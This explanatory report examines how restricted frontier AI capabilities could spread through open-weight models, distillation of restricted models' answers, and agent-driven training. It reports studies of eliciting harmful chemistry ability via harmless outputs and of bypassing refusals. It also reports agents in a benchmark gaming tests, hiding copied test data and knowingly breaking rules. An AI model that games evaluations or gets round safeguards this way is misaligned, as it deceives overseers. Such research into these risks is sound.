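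The lower price of open-weight models strengthens the objection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of attacking simulated computer networks with different models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI encountered few refusals, all from DeepSeek's model, and they were easy to get past. Someone who needs only the abilities that leading models had last winter can therefore get them cheaply and with little difficulty from an open-weight model.

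The objection seems right for most crimes. A fraudster does not need the newest model, and the harm he does with a public one counts as a risk of open release. The objection is weaker for someone who wants an ability that only the newest restricted models have. How many people could be in that position, and for how long, depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### How far open models lag

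Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. To measure the lag for each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

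That test can count an open model as having caught up when it is still somewhat behind. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and developers of closed models do not always release their best systems.

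A measure of dangerous ability is more useful here than an average across many subjects. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the longer tests because it has fewer of them. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

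More recent figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily. In October 2026, a further analysis for Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 was then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and it lagged by six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photographs of furniture assembly.

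*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller general lag. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grew by a day each day until a better open model was released. Lags measured at release, including AISI's, therefore show the gap between open and closed models at its smallest.

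The gap might also widen. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published shortly before Raschka's analysis, reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall about nine months behind because of tighter controls on chips and new defences against distillation. Raschka's measurement does not yet support this projection, although a slowdown in training would take time to show up in released models.

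Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference on the hardest tasks. After a joint test by the British and American government institutes, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber work but remained far behind the leading American models. It could not complete the hardest stages of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that standard tests of this kind run every model in the same simple software, without the specialised coding tools developers train their models to use. A criminal would presumably use whichever tools worked best, so the practical gap could be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

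### When a few months matter

A six-month lag between restricted and open-weight models is only an inconvenience on most tasks, but it matters when the newest restricted model can do something dangerous that no public model can. Until an open-weight model catches up, a person who wants that ability has to trick the restricted model, steal its weights or build something comparable. Removing refusals from a public model does not help, because the model lacks that ability.

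Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, also had strong abilities of this kind, so they were no longer limited to selected defenders. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

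Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous, so its account warrants some caution. But the general sequence it describes agrees with the independent estimates of the lag. Someone who used a restricted model to build an equivalent of Mythos Preview in May 2026 would have had its abilities months before the public did, while defenders were still repairing the flaws. By October, the same project would have given them very little that they couldn't download for free.

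Another such period may have begun in September 2026, when OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. OpenAI's statement covered only its own models, but by Epoch AI's measure the best open-weight model that October was still at the level of closed models from some months before Astra. If open models trail Astra by the four to seven months that AISI measured, a comparable public model would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

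Such a period is short for anyone who has to build something. Suppose the programmer starts on the day a restricted model crosses a threshold and takes four months to build a copy that fully matches it. If public models catch up after six months, then for two months his copy can do something that no downloadable model can. If his copy closes only part of the gap between the best public model and the restricted one, it may never cross the threshold. The objection therefore rules out slow projects and weak copies, which probably include nearly everything a beginner could do alone, even as training gets cheaper.

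It does not rule out a faster or better-equipped group, and it assumes that developers will keep publishing their best models, which they may not do. The Irish Times cites a person close to Meta as saying that the company withholds models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds adequate protections. If every leading developer did the same, an ability above that threshold might stay restricted for years, and helping someone to copy it would then make a much greater difference. The recent releases from China suggest that this will not happen soon, at least for hacking.

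A group in a hurry could start with the best open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, and remove its refusals in an afternoon. It would then need the restricted model only to close the remaining capability gap of a few months, most obviously by training on the restricted model's answers.

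## Training another model on a restricted model's answers

Distillation usually means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, a person asks the teacher thousands of questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them until it tends to answer in the same way. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a restricted model.

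### What passes from teacher to student

A good worked answer shows which steps to take, in what order, and what to check. A student model trained on many such answers can also improve at other problems. According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a student can also learn from the teacher model's reasoning, or from its judgements about which answers are better and why.

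Reasoning is especially useful for training because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Many recent models work through a task in writing before they answer, and OpenAI shows customers only a summary of that text. In an internal study, the company trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One version got the exact reasoning and the other got what a customer would see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first version usually did better after an initial round of training. After a second round, it stayed ahead only at the highest level of computing power tested and fell behind at lower levels. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of hacking abilities, but these mixed results support that only weakly.

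A student model does not necessarily inherit its teacher's safeguards. Filters and account monitoring are part of the service around the teacher, so training on its answers will not reproduce them. A student trained on many refusals will learn to refuse, but if the questions are harmless, the teacher will not refuse them and the training set will contain no refusals. The student may already refuse some requests before this training, but people can remove that behaviour cheaply from an open-weight model.

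Models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the original's protections, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. A company that distils a rival's model can add its own safeguards afterwards, so the new model's safety depends on what its developer does next.

Distillation is also a lawful technique that developers routinely use to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less. The disputes are about permission, and not only Chinese companies are involved. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

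Someone can train another model on a restricted model's answers without revealing this in their requests, because each request is an ordinary question that doesn't have to mention the other model or its purpose.

### An experiment with harmless answers

Alpaca, Stanford's 2023 imitation of ChatGPT, showed that distillation could be cheap, but not how much dangerous ability it could transfer. In January 2026, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues from Anthropic, Scale AI and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published a measurement of this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They tested whether training an unrestricted model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers could make it better at a harmful task.

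The harmful task was writing instructions for making and handling chemical weapons. The researchers took eight test questions from an earlier study of Anthropic's safeguards. The student models were four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, which other people had already altered so that they never refused. They would attempt all eight questions but lacked the scientific knowledge to answer them well. The teacher model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had more of that knowledge but also had safeguards against giving such answers.

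In most experiments, the researchers collected the teacher's answers to about 5,000 harmless questions in a neighbouring field. They excluded subjects that might be directly useful for weapons, so that any improvement could come only from harmless material. They then trained each student on the answers and gave it the eight test questions.

They reported the results as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between a weak and a strong model that the weak one closes after training:

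PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the score on the test, W is the weak student before training, F is the same student after fine-tuning, and S is the strong model. In this experiment, S was Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the researchers bypassed its refusals.

As an invented example, suppose the student scores 1.0 before training and 2.0 afterwards, and the strong model scores 3.5. The student has closed 1.0 point of the 2.5-point gap, so its PGR is 40%. A PGR of zero means that training made no difference, a negative one means that it made the student worse, and one above 100% means that the student overtook the strong model. A student with a PGR of 40% does not necessarily succeed at 40% of the tasks. If the original gap was small, the student may hardly have improved.

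Of the four students, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the largest share of the gap, averaging 38.8% over the eight questions. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, recovered the least, at 24.7%.

The researchers also tested whether the student models could improve as much without Claude's answers. They trained the students on answers the students had written themselves, and separately on chemistry textbooks ranging from high school to undergraduate level. Both alternatives produced small gains at best, and sometimes made the student worse. This is some of the most direct evidence that a restricted model can supply something a person could not easily get elsewhere. However, neither alternative used a stronger open-weight model as the teacher. Someone could do that today without risking a ban, and if it worked nearly as well, the restricted model would add little.

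### Better teachers and more distant subjects

The researchers then changed the teacher and the training material but kept Llama 3.3 70B as the student. The table gives the average gap recovered in each case, always measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teacher | Training material | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless answers, main set | 38.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Harmless answers to questions on the same subjects | 71.1% |
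| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful answers | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless answers, second set | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless answers, same branch of chemistry but a less similar topic | 28.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless answers, biology | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless answers, a different branch of chemistry | 11.2% |

With Claude 4 Opus as its teacher, the student recovered 71.1% of the gap between itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model less than a year older than the teacher. This figure does not measure how close the student came to Claude 4 Opus. On one of the eight questions, the student did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovering about 180% of the gap. Each new release from Anthropic and OpenAI that the researchers tried was a better teacher than the one before. An open-weight model that looked safe enough when it was published can therefore become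 more dangerous later, if someone trains it on the answers of a newer restricted model.

More training examples also helped. On some questions the student kept improving up to 10,000 examples, but on others it stopped after about 500.

If the teacher's safeguards work perfectly, the person can collect only harmless answers, and the gap recovered falls from 50.9% with harmful answers to 33.7%. Perfect safeguards would therefore remove about a third of the benefit of distillation. The researchers built the set of answers behind the 33.7% differently from the main set, so that figure is not a failed attempt to repeat the 38.8%.

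The student's gains fell sharply when the training material came from more distant subjects. The answers in all these subjects were similar in length and format, so the drop suggests that the student learned some of the science as well as the teacher's style. Developers might therefore reduce the risk by restricting answers in one narrow subject. But those answers are harmless, and other customers have good reasons to want them.

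### Why keyword scoring misled

The experiment also shows how easily a test can overstate what a student model has learned. The earlier study of Anthropic's safeguards scored answers by counting the expected technical terms in them. An answer with all the right terms can still be useless if one figure is wrong or the steps are in an impossible order.

To test keyword scoring, Kaunismaa and colleagues had another model plant realistic mistakes in good answers. Keyword scoring caught 10.5% of them. The researchers then developed an alternative in which a strong model compares each answer with several reference answers, one stage of the task at a time, and gives a score from 0 to 8. A score of 4 means the answer is as good as the references. This method caught 50.9% of the planted mistakes.

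The researchers also asked human experts to judge 120 pairs of answers. The comparison method agreed with the experts 88% of the time, and keyword scoring agreed 75% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 72% of the time, so keyword scoring was hardly better than measuring length. The researchers therefore controlled the length of the students' answers in nearly all their experiments.

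A further check used expert-verified, published laboratory procedures for harmless substances. Keyword scoring rated these procedures about as highly as answers from the untrained Llama model, and far below Claude's. The comparison method put them first, with a score of 4.6, against 2.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Llama. Keyword scoring failed because the researchers had taken the keywords from strong AI models' answers, so it measured how closely an answer resembled those models' work rather than whether it was correct.

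This flaw is especially serious in a study of distillation, because a student that trains on Claude's answers will pick up Claude's vocabulary. Llama 3.3 70B appeared to recover 61.5% of the gap when scored on keywords, but 38.8% when scored by the better method. Imitation probably explains at least part of the difference. The better method is still far from reliable, since it missed almost half of the planted mistakes.

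### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one kind of weapon and eight questions. The results might be different for biology, or for hacking, where a student model can run its code and learn from the errors. The scores also rate written instructions that nobody followed, so the study does not show how much the trained model would raise a person's chance of success. That person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a mistake that the scoring missed might mislead them.

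The student models are also old. Llama 3.3 70B dates from December 2024, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable. A newer student would start with more knowledge, so it might learn less from the same answers, but it might also learn more from a difficult one. The study cannot show which effect is larger.

No student matched the best teacher available. An uncontrolled copy must have abilities comparable to the restricted model's, so most of these students would not count as one, even on the narrow task they trained for. Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that a student that recovers only part of the restricted model's ability could still be dangerous. Such a student may be able to help someone cause mass harm if the restricted model is far above the level of ability needed, but will probably fall short if the restricted model is only just above it.

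A group that distilled the restricted model might therefore get a dangerous ability before open-weight models had it, but only if recovering part of the restricted model's capability was enough.

The main training set contained 9.7 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, one of Anthropic's more powerful models. At that price, the answers for a set of this size would cost less than $500, not counting the hardware needed to train and run the student.

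### Distillation on an industrial scale

AI companies have accused their competitors of doing this with far larger sets of answers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three companies had targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It also said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, and such grades can guide a student model's reinforcement learning.

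Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Other American developers made similar complaints that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google had detected a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress.

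The number of reported exchanges grew during the year. In September, Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributed to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept its replies as training data. According to Exame, Moonshot then showed Claude's replies to customers who thought they were talking to Kimi, Moonshot's own model.

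OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The company counted 16,000 suspicious requests from about 4,000 users over two days, and said it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was not sure that all of it was connected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that the company gave no technical evidence for this attribution. OpenAI also gave no success rate, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the attempts had not necessarily worked.

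### What governments and the accused companies said

The American government has largely adopted the companies' view. In April, ASIS International reported that a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distil American models. The government's most detailed statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

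According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.AI had allegedly distilled models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Researchers at Graphistry suspected the same two models of being GLM-5.2's teachers. The CISA advisory makes that suspicion more credible, but it does not show how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from those models.

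China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day. It argued that they had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had already denied in July that it used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

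The ministry is right about the technique, but that does not answer the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts to get round the service's rules. The advisory, for its part, gives dates that cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

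### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development and say that it significantly reduces the time and money they need. The agencies base this largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which companies would be unlikely to run if they found the answers useless. Anthropic's account of MiniMax also supports this view. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. This would make sense if better teacher models produce better student models, as they did for Kaunismaa and colleagues.

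The number of exchanges is evidence of how much the companies wanted the answers, but it is a poor guide to how much their models improved, because the companies seem to have used the exchanges for different purposes. Some produced training examples, and others were used to grade a student model's work. The American agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude to write and improve its own software, which is ordinary engineering help. Exame reports a similar allegation that Alibaba used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model design.

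The accusers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress does not show that these restrictions have failed, because the progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It says in the same post that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips. Chinese companies have obvious reasons to present their models as their own work.

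To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the rival's answers and once without, and compare the results. None of the accused companies has published such a comparison, and an outsider would need their training data to make one. The experiment with Llama 3.3 70B is a small version of this comparison, and suggests that distillation can close a substantial part of a gap in a narrow subject. It cannot show how much distillation contributed to a model such as Kimi K3, whose developer also paid for pre-training and did much other work.

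New defences may provide a rough test of how much distillation matters. If American companies cut off their rivals' access to their models' answers and the gap between open and closed models then widens, distillation was probably important. But the result will be hard to interpret, because the gap also depends on how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, which may change at the same time.

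If a public model is nearly as good as the restricted ones because its developer trained it on their answers, the restricted models have already added to the risk of unauthorised proliferation. Measuring that risk only by comparing restricted models with today's public ones leaves this contribution out.

### What detection caught

Developers have detected some of these campaigns, but the companies running them still received many answers. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts that concentrate on a few valuable abilities, because a single request may look ordinary. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but Anthropic's February post does not give the number of answers MiniMax had received by then.

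Closing accounts does not necessarily end a campaign. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a typical week. OpenAI's monitoring therefore finds many accounts, but the company cannot count those it misses.

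Developers can also make the answers less useful. OpenAI says it has made hidden reasoning much harder to extract. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But customers still receive the answers, and Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only answers to train their student models.

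The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security adds that developers could move these users to a weaker model without telling them. Either measure would make a stolen training set less useful, but it would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake, who might not find out why their answers had got worse.

These methods work best against large or unusual campaigns. The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July involved relatively few requests, but they stood out because they were attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Kjellberg's two bans suggest that small projects can be detected too.

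Even so, Kaunismaa and colleagues used only about 5,000 answers in most of their experiments, roughly 1/3,000 of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure. A researcher or a busy software company might collect as many for legitimate reasons. None of the published cases shows how often a developer would notice someone collecting that many answers if the questions were varied and harmless. Anyone who did so unnoticed would still need a capable student model and the hardware to train it.

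## Training a comparable system, and the limits set by compute

Someone building an uncontrolled copy of a restricted model can use its answers as training data, but also needs expertise, labour and compute, meaning the calculations that chips perform during training. They must obtain all four unless they start from a public model, whose developer has already paid for most of them.

### Expertise, labour, data and compute

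A developer needs expertise to decide how large a model to train, which data to use and whether a failing run is worth saving. A restricted model can supply much of what researchers have published on these questions, but probably less of what companies keep secret. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They think such methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

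The labour of training a model consists of writing programs, cleaning data and watching the run for failures. A chat assistant reduces this work, and an agent can do most of it unattended, at least on small models.

Pre-training needs a vast amount of general text, much of which is public. Post-training needs far fewer examples, but they have to be good. A restricted model can write many of them, but it can't supply records it was never given, such as a company's unpublished laboratory results.

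A model cannot supply compute, but it can help a person waste less of it. Chips sit idle for part of every training run while data arrives or other chips finish their work. If a beginner gets half as much useful work per hour from the same chips as an expert would, he has to rent them for twice as long. Good advice could close some of that gap. But advice on known methods cannot bring the cost below what the best engineers would pay.

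### What agents achieved in ten hours

*POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can do post-training without human help. Each agent got a small base model, a target test and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. It had internet access but no starter code, training data or advice on method, so it had to find or make the data, write the training program, run it and submit the improved model.

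The researchers used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, which covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. Their overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to the tests on which the developers' own post-training had improved results least.

The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The developers' own tuned versions of the same four models averaged 51.1%, and the base models averaged 7.5%.

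The best agent tripled the base score, but about two-thirds of that improvement was available without any training. Base models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong form. On the multiple-choice science test they averaged 8.5%, although guessing would have earned 25%. When the researchers showed the base models a few worked examples, without training them, the average rose to 18.1%.

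Agents did much better on some narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's Gemma models to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had used far more compute, but it was making a general assistant, and the agent only had to raise one score. On creative writing, the best agent averaged only 7.8%, compared with 70.2% for the developers' versions.

A fraudster also wants a model for one purpose, so he might not mind if it were bad at everything else. But while an agent can automatically check thousands of function calls, because each is either right or wrong, it would have no comparable way to check whether a scam letter would persuade anybody.

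Rank and colleagues put the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so renting the chip cost at most about $30 for each combination of model and test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for over nine hours and used $4.62 worth of its developer's service. Its first attempt at training, on about 200,000 examples, ran out of time. It cut the number to 20,000, tracked down a missing file and trained again. The base model's score on the programming test eventually rose from 0% to 37.3%. The programmer with the rented machine might have spent days asking a chatbot about the same problems.

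### How agents cheated

The rules barred agents from training on the test questions or submitting a different model. An automatic judge checked each run and gave the base model's score to any agent it caught. In the later and larger part of the evaluation, it flagged five agents for a total of 23 cases of training on test material. Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs. In one case it had renamed functions in copied test questions, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 included the whole science test ten times in its training data.

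This behaviour casts some doubt on the 89% figure for function calling. Rank and colleagues present it as genuine, but in runs with three of the four base models, the same agent trained on the answers to that test, apparently because a public website had labelled the answers as training data. Later agents have also beaten the developers' versions on function calling, which makes the general finding more credible.

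Two other violations would have been sensible choices for someone building an uncontrolled copy. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. After hours of failure, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used its access to an OpenAI model to write training examples, although it had noted earlier in the run that this was against the rules. A person not bound by these rules would probably start with a finished model and a stronger model's answers. Because the benchmark forbids both, it understates in this respect what that person could do with an agent.

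If the model were trained on test questions, a beginner would end up with one that scored well but worked badly, and he might not notice if he relied on the agent's own report.

### Scores since March

Researchers have since raised the scores, partly with better models and partly by giving agents more guidance. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned the working habits of experienced engineers into procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping notes. With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about twice as much, rising from 12.1% to 19.6%. The agents used an H20, a chip with less raw computing power than the H100.

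Agents also tend to persist with a poor plan. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a study by Lim and colleagues in which agents could repair their code and repeat the training but rarely changed their original strategy when the results were bad. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system built to correct this. The system draws ideas from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so that the agent can tell which change helped. It changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary coding agent.

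| Source | Agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 with written procedures | 26.9% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | GLM-5.2 in ordinary coding software | 31.7% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 in ordinary coding software | 32.9% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary coding software | 36.2% |
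| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer system | 39.0% |
| All three | Developers' own tuned versions | 51.1% |

The best agent closed about 36% of the performance gap between the base models and the developers' versions in March, and about 72% in November. Small differences between papers mean little, because GPT-5.4 in the same coding software scored 19.0%, 20.2% and 23.2% in the three papers. The benchmark has also changed. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) cites judging rules for version 1.2, from September. The 39.0% score may also slightly overstate the system's ability, because the system kept whichever trained model had the highest evaluation score, and some of that lead may have been luck.

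The 39.0% came from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. In ordinary coding software, the best restricted model in the comparison scored only 4.5 points higher. Someone who wants an agent to do post-training can therefore get nearly the same help from a model that no company can withdraw. On this evidence, AI can replace a good deal of expertise and labour, but restricted models add little to what open-weight ones offer. That could change if restricted models prove much better at harder training jobs, which PostTrainBench does not include.

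### Why small models prove little about large ones

Each run in PostTrainBench trains one base model for one test. An agent that matched the developers' 51.1% would therefore have produced a set of specialised models with at most 4 billion parameters each, not a general assistant, let alone a copy of the agent's own model. The agents also started from base models that were already pre-trained, so the benchmark leaves out pre-training, the most expensive part of making a model.

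An agent can train a small model several times in ten hours and keep the best result. Opus 4.6 typically wrote between three and eight versions of its training program for each task. A single attempt with a very large model might occupy hundreds of chips for days, so an agent's tendency to persist with a poor plan would waste far more computing time.

Large models also need different engineering because they do not fit on one chip. Developers split the work across many chips that constantly exchange results, and Pilz and colleagues describe how hard it is to keep them all in use as the number grows. *TrainExplorer* lists larger models, training across many chips and general-purpose post-training as topics it has not investigated.

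More time may not make up the difference either. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, many stopped before using ten.

Results from small models could also understate what post-training can achieve with larger ones. When Kaunismaa and colleagues tested distillation, a 70-billion-parameter student recovered more of the gap than an 8-billion-parameter one. A capable base model may similarly need less skilful post-training to become useful. Nobody has published a version of PostTrainBench with a large enough model to test this.

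### The access effect

If a person doesn't start from a public model, he has to pay for pre-training, and the price of that falls every year. Pilz and colleagues explain the fall with a simple model of what money buys:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on compute, f_h converts that money into a number of operations (single calculations), and f_a converts the operations into p, the performance of the finished model. Better or cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. The paper calls the combination of f_h and f_a compute efficiency.

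Rising efficiency reduces the cost of reaching any given performance, so more people can afford it, which is the access effect. It also increases what a fixed budget can achieve, which the paper calls the performance effect. In the paper's illustration, a large company reaches a dangerous ability first, followed some years later by a medium-sized one and eventually by an individual. By then the large company has moved well ahead.

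The paper's examples show both effects. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. In 2023, GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Large companies had increased both their spending and their efficiency, so matching GPT-3 more cheaply did not bring anyone closer to the best model of the day.

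A criminal may not care about having a weaker model than the leading developers. If a model is capable enough to help with a weapon, it remains so when better models appear. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where even a superior model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had helped to design.

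### What a large training run costs

A worked example shows how fast the access effect could operate. It assumes that a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 50 times the 10²⁵ level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. It also assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's nominal maximum, and costs $2 an hour to rent.

Chip-hours = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million

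Cost = 347 million × $2 ≈ $690 million

If compute efficiency then improves threefold every year, the same result will cost 1/27 as much after three years. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the result will cost 1/216 as much. For simplicity, the table keeps the chip and its rent the same, so the whole improvement comes from needing fewer operations.

| | Cost | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
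|---|---|---|
| Now | $690 million | 145,000 |
| In three years, threefold a year | $26 million | 5,400 |
| In three years, sixfold a year | $3.2 million | 670 |

The assumed rent is on the low side. At the $2.50 to $3 that Rank and colleagues quote, every cost in the table would be 25% to 50% higher, and today's run would cost about $870 million to $1 billion, though a customer renting thousands of chips might get a discount. The figures also leave out failed runs, smaller experiments, data and salaries.

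The rate of improvement matters far more than the rent, because it compounds. If costs fall sixfold a year instead of threefold, the run costs an eighth as much after three years. The historical figures Pilz and colleagues collected are closer to the lower rate. Performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these imply about a 3.6-fold improvement a year, which would cut the cost of the $690 million run to about $15 million after three years. Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies about 3.2-fold a year. In another of the paper's examples, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which is at least a 3.8-fold improvement a year.

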